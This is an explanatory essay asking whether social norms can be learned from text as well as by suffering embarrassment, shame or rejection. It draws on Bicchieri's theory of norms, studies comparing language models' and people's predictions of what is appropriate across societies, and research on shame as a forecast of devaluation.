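# Learning Social Norms from Text and Learning Them by Paying Social Costs

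## The question and the terms it needs

A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, backed by approval or disapproval. People learn norms partly through explanation and partly by breaking them and seeing others laugh, fall silent or stop calling. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from text, including many descriptions of such reactions. They now predict what people find appropriate better than most individuals do, which raises the question of what, if anything, experiencing these reactions firsthand adds to learning norms from text.

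A guest at a dinner party jokes about the host's recent divorce, and nobody laughs. The host looks down at her plate, the silence lasts several seconds, and the guest feels his face go hot. A week later, someone who knows nobody involved reads a full account of the evening. Both can now state the rule that one should not joke about a host's divorce at her own table. The reader may even know more than the guest, since a written account can include what the host told her sister afterwards. Yet most people would say that the guest has learned something, or at least undergone something, that the reader has not. It is hard to say what that is, and whether it affects how either of them behaves at the next dinner.

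### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a precise definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population when enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first is an empirical expectation that enough other people follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation that enough other people expect them to follow it. For some people, these two beliefs are enough. Others will conform only if they also believe that those around them want them to conform and may punish or reward them.

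The conditional preference is the main way to tell social norms from similar behaviours. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but this is a habit because they would continue even if everyone else stopped. A convention does depend on what others do, as when people lay the fork to the left of the plate because others look for it there, but following it already suits the follower. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, adds that someone who greets strangers in the wrong way mostly hurts herself, so others have little reason to punish her, whereas breaking a social norm harms other people. The line between conventions and social norms can shift. If one of two partners has given up the signalling code she liked in order to match the other's, she will take a lapse by the other as an injury, and the pair may agree on a fine even for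 honest mistakes.

Moral rules differ from social norms in the excuses that people accept. Bicchieri observes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable defence for someone who has not paid his dues, but that no one accepts "my fellow soldiers did it too" as a defence for killing prisoners. She grants that the boundary between the moral and the social is open to debate. By her test, the divorce joke breaks a social norm, because the guest would have a much better excuse if everyone at the table had been joking about their failed marriages.

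Norms in this sense apply to situations where interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A narrowly selfish player ranks the outcomes DC > CC > DD > CD, where the first letter is the player's own choice, and so does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose expectations of others are met, ranks them CC > DD > DC > CD. Her best reply is to do what the other player does, so her choice depends on what she expects that to be. The dinner is roughly this kind of situation, because each guest might enjoy the laugh that a sharp joke brings, but all of them have a better evening if nobody makes one at another's expense.

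Taking on a norm therefore changes what a person wants as well as what she believes. Text can plainly supply the beliefs. A reader of the account of the dinner learns that the rule exists, that people at such tables follow it, and that they expect their guests to follow it too. Much of the dispute is about whether reading can also supply the conditional preference, which is not a belief.

Bicchieri doubts that instruction can convey every norm. When a norm forbids something, an observer usually sees nothing. A newcomer could sit through a hundred pleasant dinners without hearing a divorce joke and still not know whether one would be allowed. She concludes that trial and error is the only way to learn the rules against staring at passers-by and against touching people during conversation when one is not intimate with them. That seems too strong, since a traveller could read both rules in her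 own sentence before setting out. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make a more defensible distinction in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They call a norm implicit when a community cannot put it into standard words, as with how close to stand to the person one is talking to. A written rule conveys only a small part of such a norm, though a large number of written examples might convey more.

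A sanction is any response that leaves a person worse off for breaking a norm, from a raised eyebrow to exclusion. A social cost is what a person loses or suffers through others' disapproval. The silence at the dinner is a sanction even if nobody planned it. Many writers also count smiles and praise, as positive sanctions. Maire, Charafeddine and van der Henst (2022), in *Interaction and its failures*, point out that approval mostly goes unnoticed, while witnesses to a breach make their disapproval conspicuous, and sometimes exaggerate it, to deter the offender and anyone else watching.

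### Embarrassment, shame, guilt and rejection

The guest may feel any of several things after the joke. Embarrassment is the lightest, and it needs an audience, real or imagined. Psychologists disagree about its trigger. Some hold that people become embarrassed when they expect others to think badly of them. John Sabini and his colleagues held that people become embarrassed when an interaction stalls and they do not know what to do next. Harris's *Embarrassment* (American Scientist, 2006) gives cases that fear of a bad impression cannot explain, such as a diner's discomfort when friends sing "Happy Birthday" to him in a restaurant, or the discomfort of having to remind a friend about a debt. Harris suspects that no single theory covers every case. Both triggers are present at the dinner, since the guest has made a bad impression and everyone else, including the host, is stuck for something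 to say. Embarrassed people look down, smile and try to suppress the smile, and are unusually ready to apologise or make amends.

Maire and colleagues hold that embarrassment comes from breaking a local convention, while shame comes from violating a moral value or personal standard. If the guest thought of himself as considerate and now doubts it, he is ashamed. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, argue that he must agree with the judgement against him to feel shame. So a guest who finds the whole table prudish may be embarrassed, resentful, or afraid for his reputation, but he will not be ashamed. They also hold that a person can feel shame without a real or imagined onlooker, whereas Maire and colleagues consider an audience essential. An ashamed person tends either to withdraw or to try harder to become the person he had hoped he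 was.

Guilt is about harm and responsibility. The guilty guest thinks more about the host's ruined evening than about his own shortcomings, and he may not feel guilty until he is alone in the car. He usually wants to repair the damage, though some guilty people punish themselves instead. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* describes embarrassment as weaker and briefer than guilt, and embarrassed people as taking less responsibility for what they did. Most psychologists distinguish guilt, which is about an act ("I did a bad thing"), from shame, which is about the whole self ("I am a bad person"). Miceli and Castelfranchi reject this distinction because people can feel guilty for being cowards, and can be ashamed of one defect without condemning themselves altogether.

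These emotions are harder to separate in measurement than in definition, and the distinctions between them fit English usage better than they fit people everywhere. *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride* (Singh and Bhushan, 2025) reviews 23 studies, including one of 720 drink-drivers in which answers about shame and guilt formed a single factor. The review also reports that most Asian cultures treat shame and embarrassment as one emotion, which also includes shyness and modesty.

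Unlike all of these, rejection is something other people do, as when the host takes the guest off her list. Pond, Terrizzi and Kamble (2023), in *The emotional antecedents and consequences of social rejection*, note that people can use it deliberately to hurt and to punish. Rejection hurts because it signals devaluation, a drop in how much other people value someone and are willing to help or associate with them. Leary, Springer and colleagues (1998) asked 164 people to describe an occasion when someone had hurt their feelings or they had hurt someone else's. The hurtful events implied devaluation, and the person responsible was usually someone the victim knew well.

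Feeling rejected also leads to different behavior than feeling ashamed. In research that Miceli and Castelfranchi discuss, people who had done wrong and worried about condemnation felt rejected and became defensive and avoidant, while those who saw a defect in themselves felt shame and were more inclined to make amends. A person can also be rejected without noticing. If the host quietly stops inviting the guest, the guest has lost something even if he never feels hurt.

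### What reaches a language model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they split an enormous collection of text, from books and newspapers to forum threads, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Suppose a forum post begins "I joked about her divorce and the whole table went", and the next word is "quiet". A model that gave "quiet" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the joke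 as rude, but parameters that predict such posts well must in some way encode how people respond to rude jokes.

A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers next have it write answers, which they score. Human raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers often train a separate model to predict those choices, because it can score far more answers than people can read. Other scores come from AI systems that check an answer against written guidelines, or from automatic tests, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers then use a method called reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. They now rely on this method heavily, more than they did in 2024, when Leibo and colleagues wrote that the most powerful systems had not come out of it.

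A low score of this kind is a training penalty. If the model produces the divorce joke and a rater marks it down, the model becomes less likely to produce it again. In that respect, the penalty has the same effect as the silence had on the guest. When a user takes offence at an answer during ordinary use, the model's parameters don't change unless the developer later adds the conversation to the training material.

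Most of what a model learns about social costs therefore comes from people who wrote about them. In a confession, the person who bore the cost describes it, often with an interest in looking better. An advice column prints a letter from the offender or the injured party alongside a stranger's judgment. A novelist can describe what no witness could see, such as what the guest thinks about on the way home, but she has made it up. When forum members mock someone or tell him to leave, the training text contains the sanction itself rather than a report of it. The text omits most raised eyebrows and nearly all the evenings on which everyone behaved well, because nobody writes them down.

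Even so, Leibo and colleagues think that models have picked up a great deal of common sense this way. In 2016, AI safety researchers considered it hard to build a cleaning robot that would throw away stray candy wrappers but set stray phones aside for their owners. Leibo and colleagues argue that someone who builds such a robot on a language model can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

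### Two positions and five questions

On one view, norms can be learned from language alone, because people describe what they expect of each other and what happens to those who disappoint them. In *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, Browning and LeCun take the opposing view that norms do not bind a speaker with nothing to lose.

Both could be true, since one is about learning a norm and the other is about being subject to it. People who say the guest and the reader "differ" could mean any of five things, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily settle the others.

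1. What does each of them know? Norm knowledge is the ability to say or predict what people in a given setting find appropriate. The reader of one account may have as much of it as the guest, and a reader of a million accounts may have more.
2. What does each of them know about how it feels? The guest has phenomenal knowledge of that silence, meaning knowledge of what an experience is like for the one who has it. The reader can draw on awkward silences of her own. It is not obvious that a language model has anything to draw on.
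3. What moves them? Someone can know perfectly well that a joke is out of place and tell it anyway. Norm motivation, being moved to follow a norm, is a separate thing from knowing what the norm is.
4. How do they weigh the cost? The guest has paid it once and the reader has a description of it. Either could misjudge how likely it is to happen again, or how bad it would be, and they need not err in the same direction.
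5. What can other people hold them to? The host can demand an apology from the guest, tell her friends about him and leave him out next time. If a chatbot had made the joke, she could close the window, but it is much less clear what she could take away from it.

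## How well language models predict what people find appropriate

Norm knowledge is the easiest of the five to measure. Researchers ask a few hundred people how appropriate it is to do something in a certain place, have a model predict their answers, and compare the two. On American norms, recent models predict the average answer better than most participants do. They are worse at predicting how people react after someone breaks a norm, and poor at describing how norms differ between countries.

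### 555 people and 555 scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, some of them odd, that combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and praying aloud, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a lift and one's own room. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings.

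In 2025 the researchers gave the same scenarios to four models. For each scenario, they asked the model to imagine that a number of Americans had rated it on this scale, and to estimate the average rating with up to two decimals and no explanation. They repeated this five times per scenario and averaged the answers.

The researchers scored both people and models by mean absolute error, the average distance between someone's answers and the average human ratings. Suppose the average ratings of three scenarios are 2, 5 and 8. A participant who rates them 1, 7 and 8 misses by 1, 2 and 0, so her mean absolute error is 1. A model that estimates 2.5, 4.5 and 7.4 misses by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so its error is about 0.53 and it is more accurate than she is. The researchers also calculated R², the share of the variation in the average ratings that a model's estimates account for. A high R² does not guarantee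 a low error, since a model that rated every scenario one point too high would have a perfect R² of 1 but a mean absolute error of 1.

| Model | R² | Error, decimals allowed | People outperformed | Error, whole numbers | People outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 98.7% |
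| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 96.0% |

The whole-number columns give the fairer comparison. People could only answer in whole numbers, which reduces accuracy somewhat, so the researchers rounded the models' estimates as well. GPT-4.5 then beat 553 of the 555 people instead of all of them. The paper's abstract gives the decimal figure for GPT-4.5 and the rounded figures for the other three models, which makes the gap between them look wider than it is. The researchers also compared each person with the models on only the 50 scenarios that person was given, in case some sets were harder than others, and the results hardly changed.

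GPT-5 has the highest R² but a larger error than GPT-4.5, so it was better at ranking scenarios by how appropriate people find them and worse at predicting the ratings themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 often predicted the same few values, such as 4.25 and 7.85.

### Whether people and models did the same task

In *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström remarks that the test favours people, because their answers define the right answer. But it also favours the models, because each participant said how appropriate she herself found the behaviour, while the model estimated an average. A participant who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the cinema answers 9 and gets a large error, even if she knows that others would object. Averages also tend to fall away from the ends of the scale, and nobody had given the participants a reason to avoid extreme answers.

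Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness reflects a standard the rater believes others share more than it reflects a personal preference, so each rating is already an estimate of the consensus. This reply has some merit, since Bicchieri's normative expectations are also beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. But a rater can believe that her own standard is stricter than her neighbours', and the rating scale gave her no way to indicate this. The researchers themselves suggested giving people and models an identical task.

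*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to estimate the average American ratings of the 555 scenarios and compared their estimates with those of six models. The models clearly outperformed the average person. Even when asked for a population average, people often gave an extreme answer, as if the behaviour were simply right or wrong. The difference in instructions therefore does not explain the models' lead. Part of the lead may still come from skill with numbers, since a person can know that opinion on kissing in a cinema is divided but fail to turn that into a rating of 4.6.

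Language models did less well on a test of general common sense. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether most other people would agree. They scored each respondent by the geometric mean of how often it sided with the majority and how often it predicted the majority correctly. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people.

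Many of those models were older or much smaller than the ones in the norms tests, and the statements ranged well beyond norms. The scoring also matters, because Claude 3 Opus lost marks for disagreeing with the statement about showing up, even though it correctly predicted that most people would accept it. A yes-or-no format also gives no credit for knowing that 57% of people agree rather than 90%, and models are good at that kind of estimate. Nguyen and colleagues mention one possible explanation for this ability: so many people contributed to the training text that a model works as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". On that account, a model would be expected to predict better than a single participant because it is closer to a crowd.

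### Errors that models share

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues found that each person misjudges different scenarios, so averaging many people's estimates cancels out errors and makes the result much more accurate. Averaging models' estimates helps little, because models from different developers misjudge the same scenarios, as do repeated runs of the same model.

The formula for the error of an average shows why. If *n* estimators have errors with variance σ² that are as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. When ρ is 0, averaging 100 estimators reduces the typical error to one tenth of a single estimator's. In the 2025 test, the correlations between pairs of models ran from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), with a mean of about 0.5. At 0.5, averaging even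 100 models would only reduce the typical error to about 70% of a single model's.

In the 2026 study, groups that mixed people and models gave the best estimates. People's answers must therefore contain some information that the models' answers lack. People may have learned it just by watching others in places like churches and cinemas, so the result doesn't show that they learned it by being sanctioned. The target is also an average of people's ratings, so a group of people estimating it is partly estimating its own views.

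The scenarios that several models got wrong give some idea of what is missing:

- **Reading in church.** People gave it 6.4 on average. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, Claude Sonnet 4 was lower still and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.5 points too low, but GPT-5 was 1.6 points too high.
- **Mumbling at the movies.** People gave it 4.0, and all four models estimated between 1 and 2.
- **Kissing at the movies.** People gave it 4.6, and all four models estimated between 6.1 and 7.5.

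Strimling and colleagues think that the participants pictured someone reading a hymn or a prayer, while the models took reading to be a private activity that disturbs the service. If so, the wording is ambiguous and we can learn little about norms from the error. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction, which fits this explanation. The models' varied answers on reading in class, which people rated 7.9, fit it too. GPT-5 was almost exactly right, while Claude Sonnet 4 was 5.7 points too low, perhaps because it took the phrase to mean reading a novel under the desk. Adding a few words to the prompt to specify the kind of reading would test this explanation.

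The error about kissing at the movies looks more like a result of skewed portrayal. Films and novels often show couples kissing in the cinema but rarely show the people nearby who are trying to watch. A model trained on these scenes learns the norm from the couple's point of view. More text from annoyed cinemagoers would presumably correct the error.

The error about mumbling is the one most likely to come from a lack of experience. Mumbling is usually a fault, but in a cinema it is the most considerate way to talk, and people who have whispered through a film know this without having read it. Yet the exception takes only one sentence to explain, so texts could convey it even though they tend to leave it out. Large errors also do not always persist from model to model. GPT-4.5's worst miss was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 4.7 points too low, but none of the three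 later models was off by much more than a point.

### Predicting the reaction to a breach

The dinner guest learned that his joke was out of place, and also who would fall silent, who would rebuke him and who would let it go. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), including Bicchieri, tested how well language models predict such reactions. They wrote up 450 norm violations from a collection of everyday situations, varying whether the violator was a man or a woman. They asked 871 Americans what the violator would feel, what observers would feel, and what observers would do and should do. The observers were family and close friends, acquaintances and colleagues, or strangers. The researchers then put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They named the resulting dataset NormReact.

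People most often expected the violator to feel guilt (22%), embarrassment (20%) and shame (19%). The three leading commercial models came fairly close, with 19–27% for guilt and 13–17% for shame, while the three smaller open-weight models overestimated both. Guilt and shame were more closely associated in the models' answers than in people's, and shame and embarrassment less closely.

The models did worse at predicting observers' emotions. People expected some observers close to the violator to feel shame or guilt themselves (a combined 19%, compared with 9% for strangers). The models predicted 4–11% for those close to the violator and almost nothing for everyone else. If the guest's wife felt ashamed on his behalf, the models would mostly have missed it. They also predicted anger, disgust or contempt in observers more often than people did.

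The models also expected too much punishment. People thought that close friends and relatives would confront a violator fairly often (35%), acquaintances seldom (12.5%), and strangers least (8%). The share they expected to do nothing rose from 22% for close friends and relatives to 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. The models tended to predict gossip and spoken rebukes for every kind of observer, although several of them shifted towards inaction for strangers. When asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip to open confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint.

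Models can differ in the kinds of errors they make, which overall scores may not show. When Claude Opus 4.5 predicted a reaction from a stranger, it was wrong 20% of the time, and it missed 27% of the reactions that people expected. Llama 4 Scout, an open model, missed only 4% of those reactions, but it was wrong 31% of the time when it predicted one. A worried user who asked Llama how passers-by would take her behaviour might therefore be told to expect disapproval that never comes.

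Rai and colleagues suggest that training text contains more moral outrage than everyday tolerance, and that later training may reward decisive condemnation. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The first is plausible, since people rarely write about lapses they tolerate.

The human ratings are a weaker benchmark here than in the appropriateness tests. Some scenarios had as few as three raters, who agreed only moderately, and the models answered the survey without being told to estimate an average. The raters also predicted reactions rather than reporting them. The researchers note that people tend to overestimate how much others will punish, so real observers may be milder than the raters expected, and the models may be further off than the figures suggest.

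### Norms in other countries

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) extended the appropriateness test beyond the United States. It used a survey in which 25,422 people, most of them students, in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations from −2.5 to +2.5 (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*). GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society.

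Within a society, the models' estimates correlated strongly with the ratings of the 150 scenarios, at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. But estimates can correlate strongly with the ratings if they reflect only norms that hold almost everywhere, such as that people may talk at a party and should not shout at a funeral. To test whether the estimates also captured differences between societies, the researchers compared them with the ratings across the 90 societies, one scenario at a time. The average correlation dropped to between 0.23 and 0.33.

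The models also made societies look more similar than they are, with differences only 43–49% as large as those in the survey. Some shrinkage is useful when predictions are weak, because guessing near the world average keeps squared errors small. The best spread for this purpose is the true spread multiplied by the correlation between the predictions and the truth, which here would be between a quarter and a third of the true spread. The models' predictions therefore varied too much, if anything, given their accuracy. Their main weakness is the low correlation, and the researchers cannot say whether the models lack the information or the prompts failed to bring it out.

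Accuracy varied greatly with the behaviour. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues found that models do better on behaviours that people consider vulgar, possibly because people write more openly about how societies differ in judging them. Travel guides, for example, are more likely to mention norms about kissing in the street than about reading a newspaper on the bus.

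Asking the models in the local language helped modestly, but not for Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Respondents in those two countries had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the countries in either language. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, and the fourth gave answers closest to those it gave for Australia.

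The models' lead over individual people was also smaller and less consistent. Averaged over the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than 82% of respondents, and the other three models beat between 46% and 58%. GPT-5.4 beat only 2% in the society where it did worst. The models were generally poor at estimating how norms had changed. When asked to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, three of them got the direction of change right for 46–52% of scenarios, below the 56% they would have scored by always answering "more permissive now". Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right for 65%.

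Smaller studies suggest that a national average is itself a rough target for prediction. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that the country and the scenario shifted judgements more than the age or gender of the people involved, but that people still disagreed noticeably about scenarios set within one country. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026), models gave free-form answers about 3,000 Danish social dilemmas. They agreed with people more on concrete matters, such as disputes between neighbours, than on abstract moral questions.

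The newest models in the 90-society comparison date from early 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones, but these may not do better on this task. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on most measures, though it answered without the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5 used, and the researchers warn against ranking models by these figures.

### What this means for theories of embodiment

According to theories of embodied cognition, concepts develop from perception, movement and bodily contact with the world. In strong versions of these theories, nobody can understand social life without taking part in it. Strimling and colleagues present their results as a challenge to these strong versions. Their argument has the following steps.

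1. If strong embodiment is true, a system that has never taken part in social situations cannot understand social norms.
2. Language models have never taken part in social situations and have learned about them from text.
3. These models predict what Americans find appropriate better than most Americans do.
4. Anything that predicts norms this well understands them.
5. So strong embodiment is false.

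The third premise is well supported for the United States. One such case is enough because the strong theory rules out any, so the poor results on other countries don't save the theory. The phrase "text alone" in the second premise is an overstatement, since a training penalty for a rude answer is a form of social feedback. But the strong theory requires bodily experience, such as being in a cinema and being corrected for mumbling, and a training penalty doesn't supply that.

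Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Strimling and colleagues distinguish the ability to extract a collective judgement from human-like understanding, so their conclusion is narrower than the argument above. Researchers writing in Scientific American asked models and people to judge how reliable news headlines were. The models often reached similar verdicts to people, but they justified them by patterns in language, while people referred to outside facts and earlier experience. Although this shows that models and people can reach the same verdict on different grounds, it is weak evidence about norms, because it concerns headlines and because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its verdict.

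A defender of strong embodiment can therefore reject the fourth premise, but she must then explain what understanding a norm involves beyond predicting judgements about it. If her answer is predicting reactions, NormReact gives her some support, although the models it tested showed bias rather than a lack of knowledge. Her theory becomes much more plausible if understanding a norm means knowing how embarrassment feels, but then it is no longer about norm knowledge.

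The models' success is compatible with several weaker theories. Moderate embodiment theories, which allow people to gain abstract social knowledge from language that describes embodied experience, fit it well. On this view, experience is necessary for the community that produces the text but not for each learner, much as blind people learn a good deal about colour from those who see. No test on models trained with human writing could refute this view, because that writing draws on other people's experience.

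Alternatively, learners may need first-hand experience to learn norms that people rarely write about, such as when to let a lapse pass or how Algerians and Saudis differ over everyday behaviour. The models' errors are concentrated in roughly these areas. But first-hand experience includes a lot of watching other people, and none of these studies compares people who were punished for breaking a norm with people who only saw it happen to someone else. The studies show that text leaves gaps in knowledge of norms, but not that a person has to bear a social cost to fill them.

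## What embarrassment, shame and rejection are for

If being sanctioned teaches people something that reading does not, the unpleasant feelings that come with a sanction are the obvious place to look for it. Psychologists have proposed three main functions for these feelings. First, shame lets a person estimate, before acting, how much an act would lower other people's opinion of her. Second, embarrassment and hurt feelings alert her when her standing is falling. Third, when others can see that she is embarrassed or ashamed, they may trust her more and may learn a norm from her. A written report can serve much of the first function and a good part of the third. It is a poor substitute for the second, because a warning about falling standing is useful only to the person whose standing is falling.

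### Estimating a price

Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016), in *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, propose that shame evolved as a defence against devaluation. Our ancestors depended on others to share food and help with their children, so anyone the group came to value less could expect less help and more harm. On this account, which they call the information threat theory, much of the protection shame gives comes before a person has done anything wrong. A person who considers stealing already feels some shame at the thought, and the strength of the feeling predicts how far others would devalue her if they knew.

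Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, describe the decision as a comparison between what an act brings in directly and what the resulting devaluation costs, scaled by the chance that others find out. If *b* is the benefit, *p* the chance of discovery and *d* the cost of the devaluation, the act pays only if

*b* > *p* × *d*.

Suppose the dinner guest thinks of telling his joke in the kitchen, where the host cannot hear it. The laugh is worth 2 to him, but there is a 0.3 chance that someone repeats the joke to her, and he would lose 9 if she thought less of him. His expected loss is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so he does better to keep quiet. If he estimates the loss from her lower opinion at 5, he expects to lose only 1.5, and he tells a joke that leaves him worse off by 0.7 on average. If the loss is really 5 and he feels as much shame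 as if it were 9, he gives up a joke that would have gained him 0.5 on average. The break-even loss is 2/0.3, or about 6.7, so an error in his estimate changes his decision only when the estimate and the true loss are on opposite sides of that number.

This rule covers only part of what keeps people considerate. When there is no chance of discovery, it favours any joke that gets a laugh. The 2016 paper attributes restraint in such cases to guilt, which it describes as a guard against giving too little weight to another person's welfare, whether or not that person finds out.

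To test the theory, the researchers wrote 29 short scenarios, such as having poor table manners, not knowing how to load a gun, and getting caught at an acquaintance's wedding cheating on one's wife with a food server. One group of participants rated how negatively they would view someone of their own age and sex in each situation. A separate group imagined being in each situation and rated how much shame they would feel. The researchers averaged each group's ratings for each scenario and correlated the two sets of averages.

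The 2018 study used 12 scenarios in 15 small communities, including Shuar foragers in the Ecuadorian Amazon, herders in Tuva and Mongolia, and fishing villages in Japan. Many participants could not read. *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* (Cohen, Chun and Sznycer, 2020) repeated the original test with students in Hawaii, with predictions and analysis registered in advance. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* (Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer, 2023) placed 25 actions in three settings each, for example yelling at a rock concert, on the metro and in a library.

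| Study | Participants | Scenarios | Correlation of shame with devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sznycer and colleagues, 2016 | 118 in the United States | 29 | 0.69 |
| | 155 in India | 29 | 0.79 |
| | 165 in Israel | 24 | 0.67 |
| Sznycer and colleagues, 2018 | 899 in 15 communities | 12 | 0.84 on average (0.69 to 0.94) |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2020 | 81 in Hawaii | 29 | 0.73 |
| Leroux and colleagues, 2023 | 76 in the United States | 75 | 0.95 |
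| | 62 in India | 75 | 0.80 |

The match is fairly specific to shame. When new American participants rated how sad or anxious the 29 situations would make them, sadness correlated with devaluation at 0.23 and anxiety at 0.37, compared with 0.79 for shame. The match also holds, though less closely, among acts that differ little in how bad they are. Within the 25 scenarios that Leroux and colleagues chose as examples of appropriate behaviour, the correlation was 0.57 in the United States and 0.46 in India.

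Participants in all these studies rated imagined acts. Few of them are likely to have been caught with a food server at a wedding, yet as a group they ranked the situations in much the same order as the people who would have judged them. Their forecasts did not depend on having committed the offence, so they resemble the reader of the dinner story more than the guest. But they had all lived among other people and presumably met with disapproval for something. We therefore cannot learn from these studies whether someone who had never met with disapproval would forecast as well.

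### What the shame ratings measure

These ratings may not measure shame. Cohen and colleagues point out that a participant who has never won a marathon or had a disfiguring accident may answer by imagining how she would view someone else in that position. She would then be doing the same task as the other group, and a high correlation would show only that people agree. Leroux and colleagues similarly worry that both groups may have simply rated how bad each act was.

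As with the language models' estimates, a high correlation does not rule out that all the forecasts are too low. If everyone underestimated every devaluation by 4 points, the guest in the kitchen would still estimate a devaluation of 9 as 5 and tell his joke. The averages also hide the errors of individuals, who each have to act on their own forecast. And the audience groups reported how negatively they would view someone, which is a milder response than refusing to help him. None of the studies varied the chance of discovery or followed a real offence.

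A rival view, attributional theory, holds that people feel ashamed when they fail to meet their own standards, and that worry about what others think comes afterwards. Leroux and colleagues concede that the correlations do not rule this out, because people in one community mostly share the same standards, so they turn to other evidence. Victims of torture and rape often feel shame although they know they did nothing wrong. In experiments, people felt more ashamed when they saw signs that others valued them less, even when they knew they had treated those others well. People also feel more shame over the same act when it is public than when it is private. These findings fit the view that shame responds to other people's opinions better than they fit the claim, described earlier, that a person must agree with the judgement against him to feel shame.

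The evolutionary part of the theory has weaker support than the forecasting part. Sznycer and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper that such a regular match between shame and devaluation, found in places so far apart, points to natural selection. Communities that were close together, or had similar languages or religions, agreed no more than distant ones did, which counts against cultural contact as the explanation. But people everywhere have reasons to dislike thieves and the lazy, and anyone can learn that while growing up. The researchers also worded the scenarios in general terms to suit every community, with "He is lazy" instead of "He fishes only once a week". When the 2016 team wrote scenarios on which Indians and Americans disagree, shame in one country no longer matched devaluation in the other. The theory predicts this, but so does the idea that people learn local standards. The data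 are good evidence that people know roughly what their neighbours would hold against them, but provide little evidence of how they came to know it.

A reader can learn much of this from text. Language models predict American ratings of appropriateness well, so the size of *d* can largely be learned this way. But models tend to predict more punishment than people do, so a model's advice to the guest would probably overstate the devaluation and make him too cautious. The chance of discovery is harder to learn from text because it depends on who is in the kitchen and whether they gossip.

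The social consequences of giving offence also vary from person to person. People with many qualities that others value can give more offence before they lose their friends, and Sznycer and colleagues report that such people are less prone to shame. The consequences of the joke for one guest are therefore a poor guide to what they would be for a more popular one. A person can learn how much offence he can get away with from years of first-hand reactions, although a frank friend could tell him too. A description of the consequences also lacks the unpleasantness that is supposed to deter people. In this respect the theory resembles Damasio's idea of somatic markers, bodily feelings that steer a choice.

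### Raising an alarm

Predicting how people will react can help someone decide whether to tell a joke, and embarrassment can alert them afterwards if it went badly. The psychologist Mark Leary proposed that self-esteem works like a fuel gauge. Drivers watch the gauge to avoid running out of fuel, and on Leary's account people care about feeling worthy because the feeling usually reflects whether others accept them. A sudden drop in self-esteem prompts them to find out what is wrong and fix it.

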